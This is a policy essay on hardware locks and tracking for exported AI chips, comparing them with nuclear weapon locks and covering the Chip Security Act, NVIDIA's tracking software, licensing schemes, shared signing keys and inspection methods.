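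It's better to make every chip expensive to attack, even for someone who already knows how, than to make the method harder to discover. If a harder method raised the development cost tenfold, to $500 million, an owner with 100,000 chips would still pay only $7,000 for each. That is a reason to give each chip its own secrets, to spread the checks over thousands of places, and to be wary of any secret that opens many chips at once. If someone steals the licensor's private key or finds a flaw in firmware that every chip shares, the cost of unlocking another chip falls almost to nothing. The licensor can at least respond to a firmware flaw by refusing to renew a licence until the owner has installed the repair.

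Damaged chips add to the cost of an attack. Suppose the attack costs $2,000 per chip and ruins half of them, and each chip cost the owner $30,000. For each working chip, he would spend $500 on development and $4,000 on two attempts, and lose a $30,000 chip. The total, $34,500, is more than the working chip is worth. A tamper response that works half the time could therefore make the attack unprofitable, although nobody would accept that failure rate on a nuclear weapon.

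The conclusion depends on valuing an unlocked chip at $30,000, which is fair for someone who could buy one instead. A government that can't get the chips at any ordinary price may value them much more highly. If an unlocked chip is worth $60,000 to it, even the $40,000 attack pays once it has more than 2,500 locked chips.

Nobody can say which row of the table is closest to the truth until someone outside the design team tries to break a real lock. Sandia learned this when one of its own engineers picked a switch that the National Security Agency had failed to pick. CNAS proposed similar tests for AI chips, with official teams of attackers and a public prize for finding weaknesses in the chips' existing security features.

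### Is slowing the owner down enough?

The designers reply that the lock doesn't have to be unbreakable. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of large numbers of chips, 10,000 or more, and mainly plans for a secret private project with about $1 billion to spend. He treats defence against a government that openly attacks the chips as a more ambitious goal. Petrie and Aarne ask only that breaking the lock should cost more than it gains "for most actors in most circumstances". If a smuggler needs months to unlock a few hundred chips, the lock may still keep him from assembling a cluster that could train a leading model.

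Petrie and Aarne support this standard by citing the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say made secret violations harder through surprise inspections. It's a poor example, because the convention has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after joining it. The argument doesn't need the example, though. Shops lock their doors at night even though any burglar can break a window, because a lock can be useful without being impossible to get around.

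Delaying the owner is also more useful with chips than with warheads. Ukraine's warheads would have lasted 10 to 15 years at most, so a lock that held for one year would have left them usable for most of that time. An AI chip becomes outdated much sooner. If a new generation makes the old one useless for the most advanced work in about three or four years, a lock that holds for two prevents much of the harm it was meant to prevent. This assumes that the owner can't get the new generation either, or that it comes with a better lock.

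However, the number of chips that counts as "large scale" is falling. Better algorithms let developers train a model of a given ability with less computation each year, so a few thousand unlocked chips will be more useful in 2030 than they were in 2026. Developers are also learning to train a model on chips in several places. This mostly weakens rules that limit how many chips may work together. It affects licences less, because every chip still needs its own licence wherever it is.

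Whether the reply is good enough depends on who owns the chips. Ansari separates companies, well-funded private groups and states. For the first two, the lock should make cheating more expensive than obeying. For states, Ansari asks only that an attack leave evidence, and doubts that even a state could afford to open thousands of chips one at a time. Petrie and Aarne are less sure. If a government broke with a treaty, they can imagine it assigning thousands of experts to the problem and then working through its chips systematically. At $40,000 a chip, unlocking 100,000 of them would cost about $4 billion. A large government might pay that if it believed its security depended on AI, though no smuggler would.

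A state that helps to design or manufacture the chips could defeat the lock more cheaply by introducing a weakness before the chips were sold. Every copy would then contain that weakness. To reduce this risk, Petrie proposes that outsiders audit the finished design and take apart a sample of manufactured chips to see whether they match it.

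## Will buyers and host governments accept chips whose keys are held abroad?

The simplest way to avoid a lock on a chip is to buy a different chip. American missile crews had to use the missiles the Air Force gave them, so they got working locks once their superiors wanted them. Neither a cloud company in Malaysia nor the Malaysian government answers to the American President, so a locked chip will reach the company's data centre only if the company agrees to buy it and the government lets it in.

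The PAL's first condition was that the code-holder, the American government, wanted the lock. That helped a great deal because the government also had authority over the weapon and most of the people the lock restrained. It could also order NVIDIA to build locks into its chips, but it can't order anyone abroad to buy them. If anyone can require a foreign buyer to accept the lock, it is the host government, which may have no reason to want one.

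NVIDIA's position is a little like Strategic Air Command's in the 1970s. The company would have to deploy and maintain the lock, though it would rather sell chips.

### China and the H20

In July 2025 the US government agreed to let NVIDIA resume selling the H20, a chip the company had designed for Chinese customers and made weak enough to comply with American export rules. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain what the regulator called backdoor risks in the chip. A backdoor is a hidden way to get into a device or control it. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and it cited American experts as saying that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

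The lawmakers' bill was two months old and had not passed, and the regulator offered no technical evidence that the H20 contained any such feature. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Five days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer statement that also rejected kill switches. He argued that a built-in kill switch is a single weakness that every attacker will look for. His example was the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s. The government would have held spare keys to it, and researchers found flaws in it. Reber did not object to monitoring software that customers choose to install and control themselves.

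NVIDIA had an obvious commercial reason to make this case, but no company can readily prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors contains no hidden function, especially to a government that expects to find one. Pakistan had a similar suspicion about American locks for its warheads.

Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, particularly for government work. In September 2025 the regulator reportedly told the largest technology firms to stop ordering a different NVIDIA chip made for China, and later that autumn the government reportedly told state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips. In December the United States agreed to allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, but Beijing was slow to let companies buy it. By August 2026 NVIDIA was earning almost nothing from chip sales to Chinese data centres, according to a Reuters guide in The Standard,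 a Hong Kong newspaper. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that NVIDIA had stopped selling the H200 under licence to China, but had still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region over three months.

The H20 episode is only limited evidence that locks would drive buyers away. Washington bans the best chips, so NVIDIA would have lost much of the Chinese market anyway. Beijing wants its own chip industry, and a security scare helps it justify favouring domestic chips. The H20 also had no known lock, so the episode can't show how buyers would react to a real one. Still, it shows that a proposal in Congress was enough to give Beijing grounds for distrusting a chip already on sale, and a law requiring the lock would give it stronger grounds.

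In December 2025, while lobbying in Washington to sell chips to China, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA said his company couldn't degrade the chips it sells there because "they won't accept that" (Los Angeles Times, *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, 2025). He was talking about performance, but a buyer who refuses a slow chip seems unlikely to welcome one that a foreign government can stop.

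### What the Chip Security Act would do

The bill that worried the Chinese regulator is the Chip Security Act. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced it in May 2025 with seven cosponsors, including Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 to advance it on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

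The act would help officials find chips but wouldn't disable any. Huizenga offered a version of it in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Within a year of its passage, the Commerce Department would have to require every advanced AI chip sent abroad to have a security mechanism that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted".

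The law defines "mechanism" so broadly that a chip with nothing new inside it could comply. The three options are inspectors who visit a data centre and count the chips, sworn statements from an American company that runs the data centre and keeps control of the chips, and location verification. The summary in the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) likewise lists audits, attestations and trackers as possibilities.

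Some supporters have described the act as doing more than it does. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China, spoke of "denying our adversaries access to computing power" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). FDD Action, an advocacy group that urged members to vote for the bill, said in its *Action Alert* (2026) that the bill would detect and prevent smuggling. The text provides only for detection. If officials find a chip in the wrong country, they can prosecute the seller or refuse the buyer's next order, but the chip keeps working.

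Huizenga's text states that nothing in it may be read as directing the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing makes a device stop working outside a permitted area.) An earlier draft, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), proposed in August 2025, had a similar clause.

A nervous buyer would notice that the clause only prevents anyone from claiming that Congress ordered a kill switch, and doesn't prohibit one. The June text also leaves the department's other powers over exports intact. In a second stage, officials must study possible improvements within two years, including ways to prevent the "unauthorized use" of chips. They may then require the improvements they think appropriate within another two years. If Congress passes the act at the end of 2026, new requirements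 could come as late as the end of 2030. The 2025 draft was stricter about this stage, saying the department "shall" require any improvements it identified, while the 2026 text says it "may".

The act would not apply to chips in the United States either. A data centre in Texas could use the same processors as one in Malaysia without meeting the verification requirement. That is understandable in a law against smuggling, but it makes the requirement look to foreign buyers like something Americans impose on other people. Allies had no reason to make that complaint about nuclear weapon locks, because Kennedy decided in 1962 to put them on American weapons in Europe as well as on those meant for allies.

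### Where the act stood in December 2026

The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. That version had no chip controls comparable to those in the Senate's, which included the Chip Security Act and two related bills. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that in November the White House had been discussing the bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

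Eastland reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, that congressional leaders had agreed by 3 December to include all three bills in the final package with minimal changes. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act's chances were good. But the final text wasn't yet public, neither chamber had voted on it, and the administration could still ask for changes.

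### NVIDIA's tracking software

While Congress negotiated, NVIDIA began to require some tracking itself. Fleet Intelligence, the optional monitoring software it had announced in December 2025, runs on the customer's own servers and sends information about the chips, including their location, to a service that NVIDIA runs. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software can't disable a chip or change how it behaves. Customers can also inspect its code. Reber had defended a similar kind of monitoring, in which the customer chooses and controls the software.

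NVIDIA soon made the software less optional. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reports that earlier in 2026 NVIDIA began requiring cloud companies in the region to join Fleet Intelligence if they wanted to become official partners, which brings preferred access to its chips. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that some AI-specialist cloud providers outside the United States would have to use the software to show American auditors which chips they had and where. It would also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips were still there. NVIDIA says the software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

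The software checks newer chips more thoroughly than older ones. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that it works on three generations, but only the latest two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, can confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact. The H100 and H200 belong to the oldest of the three, which cannot. NVIDIA had not announced when the requirement would start or said exactly how an audit would establish a chip's location.

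TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that NVIDIA disclosed no penalty for customers who don't comply, but the company can stop selling to them. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said NVIDIA had put Megaspeed, a cloud firm in Singapore, on a no-sale list after some inspections of its shipments were blocked. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang said NVIDIA had found no proof of it.

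A supplier can enforce its terms this way without any lock, as long as the customer wants more chips. A customer who has all the chips he needs, or who set up his company for a single shipment, has little to lose by breaking the terms.

### Is tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, opposed the act in March 2026, calling its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But according to Infobae, an Argentine news site, Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that NVIDIA's representatives had said in technical discussions that of course they could do it, though they "never put anything in writing". NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster is promoting the bill and his account is unconfirmed, but it is plausible that engineers were more optimistic in private than their trade association was in public.

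There are better replies to the association than Foster's anecdote. The June text requires a study of costs and feasibility before the rules take effect, and it lets companies use audits or sworn statements where tracking wouldn't work. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September that having chips answer a server was the cheapest option. By the end of November, NVIDIA was requiring some customers to use its own version, which weakens the claim that tracking can't be done.

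None of this shows that tracking would work against someone trying to defeat it, because Fleet Intelligence has run on the servers of customers who agreed to install it. A smuggler could delete the program, disconnect the server or try to fake its reports. The association was probably wrong about whether the software could run, but it had a point in calling the system untested.

The June text requires officials, in their study of improvements, to examine how easily someone could tamper with each mechanism and to estimate what tampering on a large scale would cost. A thorough study could replace some of the guesses about what it costs to unlock each chip.

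### Foster's licensing bill

According to Infobae, Foster plans to go further and introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip. Each chip would have to verify its licence before going online. Of the three American measures, this is the only one that resembles a PAL.

| Measure | What it does | Can it stop a chip? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
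| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to verify that exported chips haven't gone astray | No | Expected in the final defence bill, but not law |
| Fleet Intelligence | Reports which chips a customer has and where they are | No | NVIDIA requires it of some overseas cloud providers |
| Foster's licensing bill | Makes a chip verify a licence before going online | Yes, if the licence is missing | Planned for 2027 |

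Foster had not published a text, so it isn't clear who would issue the licences, how long they would last or whether American data centres would need them. For foreign buyers, a licence that NVIDIA renewed automatically for any paying customer would be a minor nuisance, but one that the Commerce Department could withhold during a trade dispute would be a serious concern.

### What a buyer would get in return

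A buyer may accept a lock because the alternative is fewer chips. The 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act said that better verification could allow more flexible export controls and "streamlined and larger shipments" for foreign partners. The 2026 text sounds less generous, but it still calls for officials to recommend where they could relax the rules for chips with security mechanisms.

The American armed forces accepted PALs in a similar bargain, because locks let them disperse weapons that Kennedy would otherwise have kept back. The bargain worked because the services could see what they would gain. The act offers foreign buyers only a recommendation, which officials may ignore. The Congressional Budget Office expects the government to deny more export licences under the act. Sales could become easier for buyers who can account for their chips while refusals increase for those who can't,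 but a buyer has no guarantee of being in the first group.

Tighter controls make the offer more attractive. On 17 November the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Chinese companies have gone for computing power. An honest data centre in one of those countries now has a much better reason to prove where its chips are. Before the restrictions, it would have given up some privacy by accepting tracking and gained little in return.

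Buyers also have few alternatives. Switching from NVIDIA to another American designer wouldn't help, because the Chip Security Act applies to exported AI chips whoever designs them. A Chinese company can buy from Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, or rent computing power abroad, but Congress and the Commerce Department are working to limit both options. One of the bills that accompanies the act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling China the machines it needs to make better chips. A new Commerce rule restricts Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power in overseas data centres.

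Tighter controls can make a buyer accept terms he dislikes, as Ukraine did when Russia supplied its reactor fuel, but they also give him a reason to find another supplier. The June text of the Chip Security Act appears to anticipate this. It requires officials to assess each year how competitive foreign AI chips have become, and lets them waive the requirements if, among other things, the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness.

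### What a buyer might lose

In June 2026 an order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic, an American AI company, to cut off its newest models. Customers generally use such models over the internet, so the company can withdraw them without touching anything the customer owns. By contrast, if Washington turns against a country today, it can block further chip sales, but the chips already in that country's data centres keep running.

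An operating licence would remove much of that difference. A company that had bought its chips, housed them and built a business on them would depend on a renewal from abroad, much as a customer of an online model depends on continued access. The June order concerned models and doesn't show that the department would ever stop a friendly country's chips. But a foreign customer could think this unlikely and still wonder what it would do if the renewals stopped, and whether a Chinese chip with no American key might be safer, even if it were slower.

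The American government already claims some say over chips after their sale. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November and covers equipment already in place. A data centre may need an American licence if it starts using covered chips that it already owns to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. A data centre that ignored the rule could keep computing until somebody caught it, but a lock in the chip could enforce the rule automatically.

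Reber's warning about security applies much more to licences than to tracking, because a stolen signing key or blocked renewals would affect every customer at once. Tracking has smaller risks, but the June text would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The text also directs officials to study whether the later mechanisms could introduce new vulnerabilities, and to prioritise reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity.

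Reber's distinction between user-controlled software and a built-in kill switch has also become harder to maintain. Fleet Intelligence still can't stop a chip, but it quickly went from optional to compulsory for some buyers, who must install it to keep their supplier. That would give little comfort to anyone in Beijing who doubted NVIDIA's assurances in 2025.

### The smuggler

A smuggler will agree to any condition when he buys chips. He may even welcome tracking if it helps his front company look respectable, but he will disable it when he ships the chips. Tracking can still catch him, because inspectors have a reason to visit when a chip stops responding. Catching smugglers this way may be the best use of the act, and it doesn't require their cooperation after the sale.

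Nobody knows how much smuggling there is. C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit trade, traced $13.4 million of NVIDIA processors along regional smuggling routes between 2022 and 2025, while American authorities think the total is billions of dollars. In October 2026 NVIDIA called the known diversion insignificant. Two months later Huang acknowledged at the Senate hearing that computers with the company's chips had been smuggled into China, and blamed buyers several steps removed from NVIDIA's own customers. Tracking would help measure the smuggling, since the company often doesn't know who ends up with its products.

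The smuggler answers, in a sense, to the government of the country he ships from. Singapore is investigating Megaspeed, and it has its own reasons to stop traders from using the country as a cover. The smuggler is like the Turkish colonel who might have seized a bomb against Ankara's wishes. If the host government is willing to send the police, the mechanism only has to raise the alarm before the chips leave the country.

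It does much less once the chips have been smuggled to China, because the buyer there has working chips and no reason to connect them to an American server. An expiring licence would be useful here, and it wouldn't need the buyer's consent, since the lock would already be in the chips when the smuggler bought them.

### A company in a friendly country

An honest company wants good relations with its supplier and may not mind proving where its chips are. Fleet Intelligence suggests that at least some customers accept tracking, though the 100,000 chips it covers are poor evidence of enthusiasm. Some customers joined when the software was optional, but others may have joined to get preferred access, and more will now have to join.

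The company's government may be harder to persuade than the company. The company has to send information about its equipment to an American firm, which may show it to American officials. Some countries require certain data to stay within their borders. The June text directs the Commerce Department to explain how the act would work in those countries and to be flexible where their laws require it. A friendly government might accept inspections, by people it has vetted, instead of constant reports from the chips. The act permits this because its requirements can vary by region and by company.

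A licence would be much harder to accept. Allied governments put up with American locks on bombs that the United States owned, but a data centre owner has paid for his chips and expects them to be his. If hospitals, banks or an army came to rely on those chips, the host government would have to consider what happens when it disagrees with Washington. It might ask for long licences or a share in the keys. It might also ask for a promise not to withhold renewals for political reasons, though it would then be relying on American good faith, as Britain was in 1983.

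The burden would also fall mostly on customers who intend to obey the law, although Congress wants to stop smugglers and Chinese buyers. Most exported chips go to these law-abiding customers, so they would do most of the renewing and suffer most of the failures.

### A hostile host government

A hostile government can avoid the lock by telling its companies not to buy the chips. China has already done something close to this with chips that had no known lock. A hostile government could also let companies buy the chips and order them to remove the monitoring software, and American inspectors would have no access.

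Location verification, which a hostile government might tolerate, hardly matters in this case, because everyone knows where the chips are if a government openly takes over a data centre. The United States would want to stop the chips from working, and only a licence or some other disabling lock could do that. A hostile government therefore has most reason to refuse the mechanism that might restrain it.

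The government might still end up with locked chips in two ways. It might want the chips badly enough to accept the lock, expecting either to comply with its terms or to break it later. This seems more likely for a small country with no chip industry than for China. Or it might get locked chips without having agreed to the lock, through smuggling or in a data centre bought when relations were still good, much as Ukraine inherited warheads with locks it had never agreed to.

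## Could a chip lock bind the governments that sponsor it?

Suppose the United States and China agreed to cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI model, and built a lock into every advanced chip to enforce the cap. If the US Commerce Department held the only key to American chips, it could license an American data centre to exceed the cap whenever it liked. The lock would therefore give Chinese officials no more assurance than an American promise. Americans would have the same problem if China held the only key to Chinese chips.

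PALs needed only one code-holder because the United States used them to restrain crews, allies and thieves, not its own president. A lock that has to restrain its sponsor needs someone else to hold at least part of the key.

In the simplest arrangement, each government would license the other's chips. In *Part III*, the last of the FlexHEG reports, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss a version in which each bloc of states could disable much of the other's AI hardware. They don't expect anyone to use this power often, but they think a country that was falling behind could threaten to use it to make the leader slow down or share its technology. But a government could also switch off its rival's data centres on the first day of a war, and there is no public record of a nuclear state giving a foreign country the power to disable its whole arsenal. Other proposals try to avoid relying on a secret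 held by one government.

### Designs without a national secret

The most developed of these proposals is the FlexHEG device, a sealed box in which a second processor enforces rules on an AI chip. Its designers want the whole design to be public, but an expert can hide a weakness even in a published design. Aarne and Petrie recall that people have suspected the US National Security Agency of planting subtle flaws in two American encryption standards. Cryptographers took more than a decade to find that the suspicious design choices in one of them, a 1970s cipher called DES, had made it stronger against one kind of attack. A treaty partner could be left with similar doubts about a chip lock for years.

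Engineers from rival countries could avoid such suspicions by designing the device together from scratch and giving a reason for every choice, so that any choice nobody could justify would stand out. Aarne and Petrie think this matters most for the sealed enclosure. Engineers can often prove that software and logic circuits do what they should, but the science of tamper-proof enclosures is less mature.

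Each device also needs a private key to sign statements about what its chip has been doing. If the factory installed that key, the factory's government could keep a copy and forge the statements. The device can instead make its own key from random physical noise after assembly and reveal only the matching public key. Someone still has to keep a register of which public keys belong to genuine devices. If a government added a false entry, it could use an ordinary computer to sign statements that appeared to come from a sealed device, so both sides would have to watch the registration.

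Finally, the device has to accept updates, because engineers will find bugs and governments will want to change the rules. Whoever can authorise an update can abolish the rules, so the update key takes the place of the national code. Petrie and Aarne propose that the device accept an update only if enough parties from a predetermined list approve it.

The device could store each party's public key and count the valid signatures. Alternatively, the parties could use a threshold signature, which splits one private key among them so that, for example, any three of five can sign together. To split the secret number 7, they could use the curve 7 + 2x + x² and give each party one of its values at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Only one quadratic curve passes through any three of these points, so any three parties can recover the 7. The first three would calculate 3 × 10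 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Two parties can't recover it, because for every possible secret there is a quadratic curve through their two points.

Real systems use enormous numbers, and the parties combine partial signatures so that nobody has to reassemble the key. The combined signature usually looks the same whoever signed, so governments would probably prefer separate signatures, which show who approved what.

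### Five key-holders

Suppose the United States, China, the European Union, India and a group of smaller states each hold one key. Their agreement has to set a threshold, the number of signatures needed to change the rules.

| Signatures needed | Governments that can loosen the rules together | Governments that can block any change |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | Three | Three |
| Four of five | Four | Two |
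| All five | Five | One |

In general, if a change needs k of n signatures, n − k + 1 refusals block it. (Aarne and Petrie's appendix gives n − k, which is one too few.)

With a threshold of four instead of three, one more government has to defect before a group can loosen the rules, but two governments can block a repair that the other three badly want.

The same trade-off applies to theft and loss. If thieves have a 10 per cent chance of stealing any given key, their chance of getting enough keys to rewrite the rules is about 0.9 per cent with a threshold of three and about 0.05 per cent with a threshold of four. If each party has a 10 per cent chance of losing its key, the chance that the remaining parties can't change anything is about 0.9 per cent with a threshold of three but about 8 per cent with a threshold of four. American commanders had a similar worry about PALs.

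These figures are invented, and they assume that the five parties' misfortunes are independent, which governments' decisions are not. With a threshold of three, the United States, the European Union and India could approve a rule that slowed only the type of chip China used. They might even be able to sign an update that removed China's key from the list, since Petrie and Aarne allow for updates that change how the device accepts later ones. A rule against such updates would help, but it is hard to write one that is precise enough for a chip to check and that catches every unfair change.

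With a threshold of four, China would still need a partner to block a change. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to see this danger and demand vetoes of their own. The agreement could require four signatures, including those of the United States and China. Either country could then block any change, and to loosen the rules they would both have to agree and win over two of the other three parties.

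Aarne and Petrie suggest that, to prevent abuse of operating licences, a chip might accept a licence from any one of several major states, so that it would stop working only if all of them refused. That would protect a small country from a hostile United States. But the United States, as one of the licensors, could license its own chips, so the scheme would limit it no more than one in which it was the only licensor.

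### What does a veto cost?

Sastry and colleagues worry that a veto over large training runs would give each holder enormous power. They point out that well-meant rules giving many people a veto have blocked useful projects, including some that would have served the rules' own purpose.

A veto becomes more powerful if the rules expire. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, each update might last three months, so that nobody can keep using old rules with a known bug. If no new update arrives, the device locks. If all five parties must sign every update, any one of them can shut down every locked chip in the world by not signing for three months. A government might threaten this to win concessions. It might also do it after secretly breaking the locks on its own chips, which would then be the only ones still running.

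To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let fewer parties extend the current rules when negotiations fail. But if one signature is enough, a government could publicly approve strict new rules and quietly extend the old ones for a few of its own data centres. If an extension needs three of the five, three governments acting together can still refuse to sign until the others meet their demands.

One remedy is to keep each party's signing key in a sealed device that numbers every signature and won't approve two conflicting updates, though Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. Another is to let an expired chip fall back on basic rules that would permit ordinary work but no research on the most advanced AI. They think this would be very hard to build into early devices.

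They also consider accepting the vetoes. If advanced AI endangers everyone, perhaps nobody should develop it without the consent of all the major powers. A government that expects to lead the field seems unlikely to agree to this.

### Who makes the chips?

Shared signatures don't help if a government can pressure the device's designers or makers. The US government has legal authority over NVIDIA, and the Chinese government has authority over Chinese chip firms. Either government could order a company to leave in a flaw that only that government's intelligence service knew about, and to keep quiet. Ansari considers this a more serious threat from states than physical attacks on finished chips.

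Aarne and Petrie propose putting representatives of each major bloc in the factories, sending the finished processors to randomly chosen test sites, and examining perhaps one device in a thousand closely. If a factory had altered 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one. The chance would be over 99 per cent with 5,000 altered devices, but less than 10 per cent with 100. Sampling would therefore protect well against a government that needed thousands of unlocked chips for a training run. It would protect much less well against a spy who wanted to copy a finished model out of a protected data centre, since one altered device might be enough.

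Comparing a sample with the published design also can't reveal a flaw in the design itself, because every chip would match.

Countries that couldn't agree on a design might put two rule-enforcing processors in each device, one from each bloc. The device would lock if their outputs differed. A flaw in the American processor that let American chips break the rules wouldn't help, because the Chinese processor would still block the work. Aarne and Petrie think this could let each country trust the device without trusting all its parts. But a government that could make its processor give a wrong answer on command could shut down the other side's data centres.

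A government could also openly order its factories to make chips without locks, and no arrangement of signatures would stop it. Aarne and Petrie accept this, but they expect the switch to be gradual enough for other countries to react, and they point out that no country has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. A government with a large stock of older, unlocked chips could leave the agreement faster, so they would have inspectors register those chips too.

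### An instrument that both sides have to trust

Nuclear inspectors have long used equipment installed in countries that may have a reason to defeat it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Between visits, its inspectors rely on cameras and seals. A typical metal seal closes a loop of wire around a door or container. The agency records unique marks inside the seal before using it and checks them afterwards, so nobody can substitute a copy. Anyone with wire cutters can remove the seal, but the agency will find out.

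The IAEA supplies the seals, and the host country only has to tolerate them. Measuring part of a nuclear weapon is harder, because the measurements could reveal how the weapon works. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to explore how the agency could monitor material from the two countries' weapons.

*Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, describes the method. An instrument would check whether a container held plutonium and measure the plutonium's mass and mix of isotopes (variants of the element). An information barrier would hide the detailed readings and show only whether the item had passed.

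The host had to be sure that the instrument wouldn't leak secrets, and the inspector had to be sure that a pass was genuine. The host might rig an instrument it built itself, but it might also fear that one supplied by the inspector contained a hidden recorder. Thomas Shea, who worked on the initiative at the IAEA, listed a problem with the instruments among the issues the initiative left unresolved.

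A FlexHEG device would face the same difficulty. Its processor would have access to an AI company's most valuable secrets, and a foreign government would have to rely on a signed statement that the company had obeyed the rules.

The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002 without putting any weapons material under the system. According to Shea, new administrations in both countries decided to "call it a success, and walk away". Scientists kept working on the instrument and demonstrated a prototype in 2009. Shea and Rockwood argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the initiative's model agreement could still be the basis for a real one.

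Engineers kept advancing the work after political progress had stopped. But the United States and Russia were discussing material that they had removed from their weapons programmes. Limits on computing would ask much more of both governments, because they would apply to chips that the governments wanted to keep using.

### What the seals did in North Korea

In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze a reactor and related plants at its Nyongbyon nuclear site, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored the freeze. On 12 December 2002 North Korea asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras, and warned that it would remove them itself if the agency didn't act quickly. The agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked North Korea to leave them in place.

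The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) reports that the North Koreans cut most of the seals at the reactor on 21 December. The next day they cut the seals at a pond holding more than 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained a significant amount of plutonium. By 24 December they had cut seals at the plant that made fuel and the plant that could extract plutonium from spent fuel. They then told the inspectors to leave the country.

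The inspectors watched North Korean staff cover the cameras and turn them to the wall, according to a later IAEA account. The inspectors took home the cut seals and the recordings from 15 cameras.

The system worked as tamper evidence. ElBaradei knew about the first cut seals the same day, and North Korea did not try to hide what it was doing. But the agency could no longer verify that nobody was diverting the plutonium, and it had no way to stop anyone who was. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. Other governments had almost four years' warning and failed to stop the test.

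The seals also protected only the places where the agency had put them. In October 2002 the American government had reported that North Korea admitted to a separate, undeclared programme to enrich uranium. A government that had promised to limit its computing could likewise leave every seal in its declared data centres intact and train a model elsewhere, perhaps on chips it claimed to have lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose a register of chips, data centres and factories, and expect intelligence agencies to look for secret sites.

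### Would a warning come in time?

Ansari argues that tamper evidence, backed by inspections, is the right standard for states. A lock that no government could break may be impossible to build. Inspectors have an easier task, since they only have to make secret cheating risky. If a government had tampered with 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of examining at least one tampered chip. The inspectors would still have to recognise the damage, and the government would have to let them choose which chips to examine.

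Petrie and Aarne agree that tamper evidence is enough if each side only has to show what its chips have been doing, but they want a tamper response if each side has to make a binding promise about how its chips will be used.

However, a stronger lock can make the agreement less stable. Suppose the chips enforce the rules themselves, and one country secretly learns how to unlock its own. Its rival's chips will stay locked while the rival works out what to do, and the cheating country can refuse to sign any change that would unlock them. If the chips only report on their use, the rival can drop its own limits as soon as it detects the cheating. The cheating country then gets a smaller head start and has less reason to cheat.

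Aarne and Petrie illustrate this with a simple model of two rival powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. Winning a race to develop AI is worth W, and losing is worth nothing. There is a probability D that the race ends in a disaster, which also leaves both with nothing. If the first to cheat has a chance p of winning when there is no disaster, then cheating is worth:

W × (1 − D) × p

The agreement is stable while that figure is below 1. If D is 10 per cent, cheating is worthwhile only when p is above 74 per cent for a W of 1.5, or above 56 per cent for a W of 2. If W is 2.5, cheating is worthwhile even when the cheat has only the same chance as its rival.

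The result depends heavily on how much a government values winning, as Aarne and Petrie admit, and also on how dangerous the government believes the race to be. With W at 1.5, a government that saw no risk of disaster would cheat once its chance of winning passed 67 per cent. The model still helps explain why quick detection matters, since a government caught cheating early has little time to build a lead.

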